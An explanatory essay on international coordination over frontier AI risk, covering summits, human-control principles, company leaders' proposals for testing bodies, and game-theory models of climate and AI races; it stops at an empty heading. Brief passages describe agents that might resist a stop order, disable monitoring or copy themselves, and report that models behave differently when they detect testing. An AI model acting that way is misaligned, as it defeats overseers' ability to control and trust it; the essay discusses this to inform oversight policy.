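# International Coordination on AI Risk: How Countries Could Reach a Shared Understanding of Principles

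## What countries would have to agree on

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is governments' effort to align what they know, say and do about the technology. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider field as a process that accommodates diverse interests across borders "without a single sovereign authority", so that states can act together on AI's benefits and risks. Most recent work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

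Heads of government took up the subject in earnest in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed that until that week the world "did not even have a shared understanding of the risks". Every country present, including the United States and China, signed a statement about those risks. The summit also led to a recurring scientific assessment. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and, at the extreme, loss of human control) and systemic effects on jobs and personal autonomy. It also finds that AI has real benefits in healthcare, research and education, but that these are spread very unevenly across the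 world.

### Why one country's AI becomes another's problem

Companies build AI systems in one country and sell them in many, so harm may occur far from where anyone could have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in hospitals, banks and schools used by billions of people. Of the models that the research organisation Epoch classed as notable in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it. A health regulator in a country with no frontier developer can set rules for its own hospitals, but it has little say over how a company abroad trained or tested the model in the hospitals' software.

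Misuse of AI in one country can also harm people in others. *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (Trager, 2024) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm whose AI system searched for drug candidates and penalised toxic molecules. When researchers reversed the penalty, the system proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, including the nerve agent VX. These were computer predictions and nobody made the substances, but the case shows that a small change can make a useful tool dangerous, and such a tool can be copied across a border in minutes. More ordinary misuse is already happening on a large scale. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how users of the chatbot Grok turned uploaded photographs of real people into thousands of sexualised images an hour. Accidents also cross borders,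 as when an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government portal. Strong domestic rules protect a country only partly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), because it still depends on data flows, infrastructure and supply chains that it shares with others.

Competition can also discourage caution. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments that regard AI as a source of economic and military strength face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues note that this pressure is greatest where a country perceives that others are not taking comparable measures, so governments' beliefs about each other matter as well as their beliefs about AI.

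Some AI rules may not need to be international. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to try different rules and can take years of negotiation. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The easier cases are probably those where countries can share information without losing much of an advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still exchange safety information.

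### The main actors

The United States and China build most frontier models and see each other as rivals. The European Union builds fewer, but its market is large enough that companies elsewhere adapt to its rules. Other states host summits, supply users and in some cases run an AI security or safety institute, a government body that tests advanced systems and studies their risks. The United Nations (UN) gives nearly every country a seat. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the Group of 20 large economies (G20), which includes China and Russia, then drew on them. The smaller Group of Seven (G7) started its own effort, the Hiroshima AI Process, in 2023. The few companies that build frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and Zhipu AI in China, hold much of the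 expertise that governments lack.

How many countries have to agree depends on the purpose. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to mitigate the key risks, since these three hold so much of the capacity to build and regulate AI. Roberts and colleagues set aside the question of legitimacy, but it is an important one, because Trager reports that many governments outside those three worry most about having no voice in decisions that affect them.

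### One example: human control

Several leaders have said that AI must stay under human control. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 in November 2025 for a global compact with "effective human oversight" among its principles, as Outlook India reported in *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Neither the American nor the Chinese leader had signed when it launched. Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the "core principle" that humans must always retain control, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

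A sentence like this may or may not reflect a common understanding, in which governments hold similar beliefs about AI's benefits and dangers and each knows that the others hold them. Suppose the US and Chinese governments both privately conclude that their next models might escape supervision. If each thinks the other is unworried, each has reason to expect the other to press ahead, and so has reason to press ahead too. Knowing that they share the concern would remove that reason to hurry, but it would leave others in place and would not settle what either government should do.

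A principle is a general statement of what AI development should achieve or avoid, without a test for compliance. It gives governments a public aim that critics can hold them to, but the same words can cover different aims. Modi's version emphasises that people should bear final responsibility for decisions. Burnham's first guardrail, in 10 Downing Street's full text of *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A company could accept full responsibility for an agent that it cannot reliably stop, which would satisfy Modi's version but not Burnham's. The same has happened with fairness in AI, which all G20 members support. Roberts and colleagues found that the EU's application of it to facial recognition involved bans, while China, in the name of social stability, permitted technology that recognises ethnicity.

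To close that gap, countries would need a standard, a specified procedure or requirement against which others can check a system or a developer. In a hypothetical but realistic standard for human control, independent evaluators would give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through and record whether it stops. They would repeat the test while giving the agent chances to disable its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere, and the developer would have to meet a pass mark fixed beforehand. The standard could apply only above a capability threshold, a level of ability at which agreed precautions become due. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing and not a statement of Chinese policy, recommends similar measures for risks that are widespread and hard to reverse: tests before deployment, thresholds set in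 advance, and the option of human takeover, rollback or shutdown. Western governments are therefore not alone in talking about human control or wanting to make it checkable.

Such a standard would be hard to write because standards bodies normally distil existing knowledge, and Trager observes that much of the knowledge needed for AI safety does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent that stops when told to during a test might not do so at work. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments could therefore agree on a test without knowing whether passing it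 means that people are in control of the system.

Finally, countries would have to agree on whether the principles should be legally binding. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates duties under international law for the states that join it, while governments can endorse a non-binding agreement without legal duty or penalty. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of them had worked with the agency on the tools for carrying it out. The rest faced no consequences. A binding version of the human-control principle might oblige each member state to forbid the release of any model that fails the stopping test, and other members could then call such a release a breach of international law.

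Whether a text is binding is separate from whether anyone can check compliance. The International Organization for Standardization publishes detailed AI standards that companies may ignore unless a legislature writes them into law. A treaty could bind its members to "human control" without defining it, leaving them to argue for decades about what they had promised. For a duty to have practical force, it must be precise, and others must verify that the state or company is fulfilling it. Trager takes his model from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators, not airlines, and American authorities can close their airspace to flights from a country that violates the organization's rules. He proposes that countries could likewise refuse to trade AI and its inputs with a jurisdiction that violates international standards.

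Most of this work would need a coordination mechanism, a standing arrangement through which governments align what they know, say or do about AI. It can be as simple as a regular exchange between testing institutes. The leaders who signed the September call want UN members to explore a more ambitious mechanism, an institution that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when a model crosses a threshold. The call does not itself create an agency, set thresholds or establish mandatory testing, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

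### Disagreement about facts, values and costs

Governments that fail to agree on human control may be disagreeing about different things. Part of the dispute is factual, about how likely AI is to outrun human supervision and how soon. In a letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, transcribed by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the British institute says it believes this could happen on the present course, but calls itself "highly uncertain". It also leaves open whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone, as Business Standard reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Research and a shared vocabulary can both narrow a factual dispute. *Advancing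 a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system of risk categories and cites as precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for ranking nuclear events by severity.

Even if every government fully accepted the British institute's assessment, they could reasonably disagree about whether an uncertain danger of this size justifies slowing down now or waiting for better evidence. That depends on how much risk they will accept for how much benefit, which no experiment can settle. Governments also have different priorities. Trager found that some frontier states were preoccupied with cyber and biological weapons, many countries in the global majority feared being left behind, and others mainly wanted to compete. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that President Trump has made winning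 the AI race against China a top national priority and dismissed the need for international guardrails. That position may reflect a lower estimate of the danger, which new evidence could change, or a higher value placed on American primacy, which new evidence would do little to change.

Countries that agreed on facts and values would still have to agree on how to divide the burdens of oversight. Trager gives an example from 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. That information is useful to anyone worried about AI risk, but the burden would have fallen on foreign developers and the information would have gone to the US government. The French government objected sharply. Amazon, which disliked the rule, suggested that any required reporting should come under an international regime, as in finance. The dispute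 was about who should report to whom, and hardly about the danger itself. Poorer countries have a more basic problem, because testing and incident reporting require staff and equipment. Even among the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Countries may sign the same text and still disagree on any of these points. In September 2026 the G20 countries unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, an American text under which, according to Business Standard, they should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, all G20 members, also signed the call to explore a new international institution that month. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because a government can explore an institution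 without committing to found one. But a government would struggle to pursue both energetically, and its signatures alone do not show which it intends to pursue.

### The order of the steps

In theory, governments would first assemble evidence so that they are working from the same facts. They would then agree on principles, turn those into common tests and a system for warning each other when something goes wrong, and finally make binding commitments that others can verify. Each step makes the next one easier. It is hard to design a test for a danger that half the participants do not believe in, and harder to put a duty into a treaty when nobody can tell whether a state has met it.

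Diplomats rarely keep to that order, and may have good reasons not to. At Bletchley the joint statement came first and the scientific report to support it came later. Britain's plan for its G20 presidency in 2027 puts the tests first. 10 Downing Street said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, with the "Manchester Compact", the political agreement that Burnham wants, to follow about a year later. Starting with the technical work lets engineers make progress while leaders still disagree, but governments may then have a test for human control before they agree on what human control means.

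## What AI company leaders have proposed

In *The Balancing Act*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from 5 December 2024, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Nicklas Lundblad, then the company's director of public policy, whether international bodies would collaborate on AI regulation or regions would continue to take different approaches. According to a summary by the blogger dasarpai, Lundblad saw value in working through organisations such as the UN and the OECD, but thought that geopolitical tensions and national competitiveness would probably limit such collaboration. dasarpai also lists as a theme of the conversation the need to align both general principles, such as "AI should benefit humanity", and specific practices. Lundblad's wording and emphasis may have differed from the summary. Few governments would reject the principle in that example, so most of the difficulty lies in aligning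 the practices.

In dasarpai's account, Lundblad regarded the EU, US and Chinese approaches to regulating AI as "experiments" whose successes and failures everyone would learn from over time. The EU sorts uses of AI by risk and puts stricter rules on the riskier ones. The United States leaves much of the work to regulators of particular sectors, such as health care, and China concentrates on the algorithms that distribute information and on their social effects. Lundblad wanted regulators to target harms rather than the technology itself. He also thought that immediately imposing restrictive rules on frontier models might stifle innovation, and preferred that governments first build ways of testing models and then develop standards step by step.

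Countries can only learn from each other's experiments if they can compare the results. If European regulators count something as a serious incident and American regulators never record it, a lower American count is weak evidence that American rules work better. So even if countries set different rules, they need some coordination, at least on what to measure. Letting countries experiment also works better for some harms than for others. A country with poor rules for AI in hiring mostly hurts its own job applicants, and it can change the rules later. If a country lets a company release a model that helps people make pathogens, people in every country may be harmed.

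Lundblad's employer had been more concerned about national differences a few months earlier. In May, Google DeepMind (2024) warned of "a patchwork of national testing and governance regimes" that might duplicate or contradict one another, and hoped for a common global approach to safety testing. The two positions are compatible if countries share their tests and keep their own laws about what to do with the results. Shared tests would also save money for a company that sells everywhere, since it could test a model once.

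Owen Larter, the company's head of frontier policy and public affairs, made a similar argument in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem* (2026), an interview from the week of India's AI summit in February. He said that national approaches were converging in certain places because every country wants to use AI across its economy and has to deal with the risks. He was heartened by the attention to standardised ways of testing systems before release, valued regular global discussion, and said that companies have a responsibility to tell governments what their systems can do and where the technology is going. In June, Frazier and Larter (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, discussed international coordination after that spring's US–China summit and the role of the Frontier Model Forum, which Google had launched with other leading AI companies. Governments can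 adopt shared tests without a treaty or new institution, but the tests have no force until some government attaches a consequence to failing them.

### Four institutions for advanced AI

A more ambitious plan had come out of the same company in 2023. Eleven researchers, including Bengio and Trager, wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) while working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper lists jobs that would have to be done internationally, such as building consensus on risks, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs like advanced chips. It divides these jobs among four possible institutions, and leaves open whether to found new bodies or give existing ones new tasks.

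A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It would draw on published research and the judgement of experts, whom member states might nominate. It would assess questions such as which AI capabilities could be used to cause harm, how regulation affects innovation and how poorer countries could benefit. Ho and colleagues thought its aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that there was enough science to assess. The IPCC assessment they cited involved 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 papers, while there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The commission might therefore also have to encourage new research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

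Ho and colleagues also worried that governments would expect seats for every region, and that such broad representation might make it harder to reach consensus on a young and disputed subject. They noted that AI had no established discipline comparable to climate science that could limit the influence of political interests. They suggested that smaller, less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

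An Advanced AI Governance Organization would produce safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly check who complies. It would base this work on whatever governments agree about the risks and on what states report about their own regulation. To show compliance, states could simply report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger system would audit national regulators, as the aviation organisation does, and a still stronger one would send inspectors to large data centres. States would be less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

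Speed was again a weakness, because setting international standards is slow and a frontier model from a year ago may already be outdated and widely available. To give states a reason to join, Ho and colleagues suggested that members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part, or refuse AI imports from countries that the organisation had not certified. They thought a club of like-minded states could decide faster but might find it harder to enlist other countries later.

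A Frontier AI Collaborative would address the fear of being left behind that Trager found in many poorer countries. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and obtain technology from frontier developers by contract or by paying for suitable innovation. It would then supply systems that work in neglected languages or that poorer users can afford. The model is Gavi, an alliance of governments and companies that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. If only states that accept safety rules could join, the governance organisation could also use membership as leverage. But access to a model helps little where people lack reliable internet, trained staff and local firms to build on it. Ho and colleagues were unsure that the money would do more good here than in other development work. Distributing powerful systems widely may also spread their dangerous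 capabilities.

An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory on the scale of CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies' models, so that they could develop methods for making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues were unsure that companies would grant this access, because someone with enough of it could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. The access needed depends on the research. Testers can evaluate a model through an ordinary online connection, while researchers who study its inner workings need the weights, though an older model may be enough. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how engineers build the systems, so Ho and colleagues proposed joint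 appointments.

The four institutions depend on one another. Ho and colleagues expected countries to have little incentive to adopt the governance organisation's standards without a global consensus on the risks, which the commission is meant to build. The institutions also depend on AI companies, which hold most of the models that the collaborative would distribute and the safety project would study. The plan therefore required substantial cooperation from companies such as its lead author's employer, but it committed none of them to anything.

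### Hassabis and the American standards body

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind who ran it until August 2026, at first favoured something like the commission. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, he said that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC, according to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. He complained that the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and added, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." But the IPCC had existed for 35 years by then and had not prevented that delay. He returned to the comparison in February 2025, saying "Just look at climate", and in June that year he called international cooperation "difficult".

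A year later, Hassabis asked for something narrower. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a US-led AI coalition, as Nicol-Schwarz (2026) reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, attended and said that leaders of other countries accepted that the US could take the lead on standards. OpenAI stood to benefit from American leadership, so his account calls for some caution. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reported that Canada was in favour but that no binding commitments emerged. China then called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Ho and colleagues had foreseen roughly this difficulty with clubs.

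In July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American securities firms under a federal agency's supervision. The new body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and set thresholds on them. Any model above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Weaker models, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

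The developer of a Frontier-class model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and to look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Companies would help develop the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

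In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year, under a board with a majority of independent members. He could point to events in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

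The international part of the framework takes up two sentences. Hassabis hopes the American effort will be a starting point for shared standards and will "spur the international community to reach a consensus" on the most serious risks. He does not describe how other governments would have a say in the tests or thresholds.

ITPro objected that foreign companies have little reason to submit to American approval, because Hassabis offers them only access to the American market. A European developer with many American customers would probably comply, but a Chinese developer that earns its money at home would lose little by staying out, and would have to hand an unreleased model to a rival government's laboratories if it took part. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would carry prestige, because being tested shows that a model matters. That might attract a young company looking for investors,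 but it seems a weak reason for a Chinese company to let American officials test its next model for a month.

Market access gives the least leverage over models whose weights anyone can download. The US government could stop American companies from offering such a model, but it could not easily stop people elsewhere from running it. In the same interview, Hassabis warned that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. His main sanction would therefore do little about the danger he describes as most urgent, unless other large markets adopted the same rule.

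Other critics thought the plan was too mild for the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares was disappointed that the body would evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This is a little unfair, because under the framework the body could eventually keep a model off the market and organise a slowdown. But it would gain those powers only after a voluntary stage of unknown length. The tests are also tied to release, so a company could use an untested model internally to build the next one.

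### Altman's forum and Amodei's call for a slower pace

By July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Amodei had also published proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals with Hassabis's and found much the same diagnosis in all three. The three men want outside testing of frontier models before public release, and they want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. They disagree mainly about who should have final authority. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman prefers an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would lead it, and its members would certify countries and companies.

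Altman's plan is the only one of the three that would be international from the start. It also comes closest to what Ho and colleagues had suggested about incentives, because the forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. But most of that leverage would be American, and a government that fears dependence on American companies might respond to the offer by building its own models.

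In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that shifted the focus from testing to the speed of development. The news agency ANI reported that it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No company can bring about global cooperation by itself, because it depends on governments, above all those of the United States and China.

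Amodei's other positions may make that step harder. He has pushed for export controls on American technology, including a new measure to curb China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The Chinese government has little reason to see controls imposed on it as an invitation to cooperate, and Chinese developers can fairly point out that Anthropic competes with them. One can still defend the combination, because a government that holds back chips has something to offer in a negotiation. Ho and colleagues also list control over inputs among the things an international regime might eventually need, though they were thinking of measures that the international community might explore together.

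### Are the companies asking out of self-interest?

Critics suspect that AI companies call for global rules to delay national ones, since a treaty can take many years longer than a law. They also suspect that companies want rules that will burden their rivals. Both happen in other industries, and there is some evidence of each in AI.

The clearest case of delay is Amazon's response to the reporting rule that the United States proposed for cloud companies in 2024, because Amazon preferred an international regime that did not exist. Hassabis had spoken of regulating frontier models in a couple of years, and Fry challenged Lundblad on the delay by asking why it should not happen now. Lundblad preferred to build tests before imposing rules, which is reasonable if the tests are immature, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would also say this.

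Later events count somewhat in the companies' favour. About a year and a half after that interview, Hassabis asked for a national body within months, so he had not meant "a couple of years" as an indefinite delay. Amodei's proposed agency would also be national, and binding from the start. The suspicion that companies want to delay regulation fits the 2026 proposals better when applied to state laws. The three executives want a single American system to replace the patchwork of state rules, and California and New York already regulate frontier AI. If a voluntary federal body replaced those rules, the companies would have fewer binding duties than before, at least for a time. Whether they accept the state laws until a federal law binds them would help show if the suspicion is justified.

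The suspicion about rivals is better supported. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Critics say the likely result is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would protect most small firms, but a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would have to comply in full just as it became a serious competitor. Developers who publish their models' weights would find it especially hard to meet his requirement to fix critical vulnerabilities after release, because they cannot recall the copies. The industry would also provide most of the body's funding and help write its first tests. An independent board and secret tests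 would limit that influence if they were introduced early enough.

The companies' best reply is that they are in a race and cannot slow down alone. Hassabis writes that the field needs "the time and space" to deal with the technical risks, and that competition is preventing it. An executive who sincerely believed this would ask for rules that bind everyone, including rivals, so the fact that a proposal would constrain competitors is weak evidence of bad faith. The proposals would also burden the leading companies, because a month-long review is a significant delay when rivals release new models every few weeks, and the power to block a model would apply to the most capable ones first.

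Governments can act without first settling what motivates the companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that G7 leaders accept the companies' proposal for common standards, but include government and civil society in writing them and make them enforceable. Companies that wanted only the appearance of regulation would presumably resist those changes. There is some resistance in the industry. The News' *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that Microsoft president Brad Smith, speaking at a summit in Dublin in October 2026, told his own industry that it needed to get over its allergy to regulation.

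A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays, because sincere and insincere companies would publish much the same essays. The strongest evidence is an action that a company would not take if it only wanted to look responsible. With such an action, the company gives up money or position now, outsiders can check whether it has acted, and the main burden does not fall on competitors.

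Endorsing general principles hardly meets this description. On 4 December 2026 executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in September. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National reported. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A company can support all ten without changing a release date. Support for chip controls on China is also poor evidence, because the controls mostly hurt Chinese developers and the firms that make and sell chips. The pledge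 to let in outside evaluators is better evidence, especially if they may publish their findings without the company's consent.

A 2026 dispute over military contracts shows how keeping limits on AI use can hurt a company's business. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to provide their models for "all lawful use", with no special limits on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which damaged its business with other companies, according to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google signed. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had campaigned inside the company against the deal and resigned over it, so he writes as a committed opponent. He recalls that Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and some forms of surveillance, and that Hassabis co-wrote the February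 2025 post announcing the removal of these prohibitions. Hassabis has said that the company's principles did not change.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will accept losses to keep some limits on how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would let an international inspector stop a release. Google's reversal is a reason to give little weight to any promise a company can change on its own, including promises about safety testing.

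A company would give more direct evidence by following its own proposal before anyone requires it to. Google could give Britain's AI Security Institute each new frontier model for the 30 days Hassabis suggests, allow the institute to publish the results, and commit in advance to holding back any model that fails. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same, and could support a national law that would require this of them while talks with other countries continue. In a close race, each of these steps might cost a company weeks of sales, so a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to take them.

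## Why agreement on AI is hard, compared with climate change

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it may prefer to benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. Economists call this free riding, and it is the usual explanation for the slow progress on climate change that Hassabis and others cite as a warning. AI creates some of the same temptation, since a company that delays a model for extra testing is in a similar position. But the incentives also differ, as two small games with invented numbers can illustrate.

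### Climate change as a free-riding game

Suppose that ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 5.5 and gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1. A country therefore loses 4.5 by cutting, whatever the others do, so no country cuts on its own. If all ten cut, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 5.5, so each gains 4.5 and together they gain 45. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated than if none did.

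A treaty can help, but no world government can make a country join it or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that environmental treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. We can find such a treaty in the ten-country game by assuming that the signatories do whatever is best for them as a group. If five countries sign, each cut brings the group 5 and costs 5.5, so they do not cut. If six sign, each cut brings the group 6, so all six cut. Each member then gains 0.5, because it receives 6 and pays 5.5, while the four outsiders receive 6 each and pay nothing.

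A member that left this coalition would see its payoff fall from 0.5 to 0, because the remaining five would stop cutting. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 (7 minus 5.5) instead of 6. A coalition of seven would not last, because any member could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 6 by leaving while the other six kept cutting. Larger coalitions have the same problem, so exactly six countries cut. Together the ten countries gain 27, with 3 going to the six members and 24 to the four outsiders. They would gain 45 if all ten cut. Every country would also rather be an outsider than a member, so they might argue for years about who has to join.

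Making cooperation more valuable does not necessarily help. If a cut cost only 2.5, full cooperation would be worth 75, but the stable coalition would have three members and the total gain would be 22.5. If a cut cost 9.5, all ten countries would join, but their total gain would be just 5. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, describe a consensus among economists that stable coalitions are small, except possibly where there is little to gain, but they point out that this consensus rests on particular examples like this one. Real treaties are often larger. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. But a treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them, so a large membership is weak evidence that countries are restraining themselves.

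Countries also meet repeatedly and can threaten to stop cutting emissions if others cheat. That helps, but in a version of Barrett's model presented in a text from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, even endless repetition may fail to sustain full cooperation when there are too many countries.

The ten countries in this game already have a complete common understanding. They all know the costs and benefits, know that the others know them, and agree that everyone would be better off if everyone cut. Even so, six of them cut and four do not, and more agreement about the facts would not change that.

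### An AI race between two states

Suppose that two states each choose between restraint and racing to build more capable AI. The numbers are again only illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 6 because it gains a lead, and the other gets −1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. But if either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, that reduces each state's payoff by 20. This lowers each state's average payoff by 20p.

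| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p | 3 each | Racer 6 − 20p, other −1 − 20p | 2 − 20p each |
| p = 0.05 | 3 each | Racer 5, other −2 | 1 each |
| p = 0.20 | 3 each | Racer 2, other −5 | −2 each |

A state that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 3 from also holding back and 6 − 20p from not doing so. Holding back is therefore at least as good when p is 0.15 or higher.

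At p = 0.05 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

At p = 0.20 there are two stable outcomes: both states hold back, or both race. If both hold back, a state that switched to racing would get 2 instead of 3. If both race, a state that stopped alone would get −5 instead of −2. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each chase a rabbit alone. Two states with the same beliefs about AI can end up in either outcome, depending on what each expects the other to do.

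One sceptical state is enough to start the race. Suppose state A puts p at 0.20 and state B puts it at 0.05. B will race whatever A does. A can see this, so it expects a payoff of −2 if it races and −5 if it holds back, and it races too. By A's own estimate, it ends up 5 worse off than under mutual restraint, and it cannot recover any of that loss by holding back alone.

A may race because it suspects that B is sceptical, even if B is not. At p = 0.20, A should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that B will race. In general, the limit is 1 − 0.15/p, which gives 50% at p = 0.30 and 75% at p = 0.60. So the more dangerous both states believe racing to be, the more they can mistrust each other and still hold back.

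In this game, unlike the climate game, common understanding can therefore lead both states to hold back without penalties or a world authority. This works if both believe that p is at least 0.15 and each knows that the other believes it. But if the evidence convinces both that p is 0.05, they will race despite agreeing. If they are already racing when they agree that p is 0.20, they may continue because neither wants to stop first. They would have to stop together, and each would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

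### How published models differ

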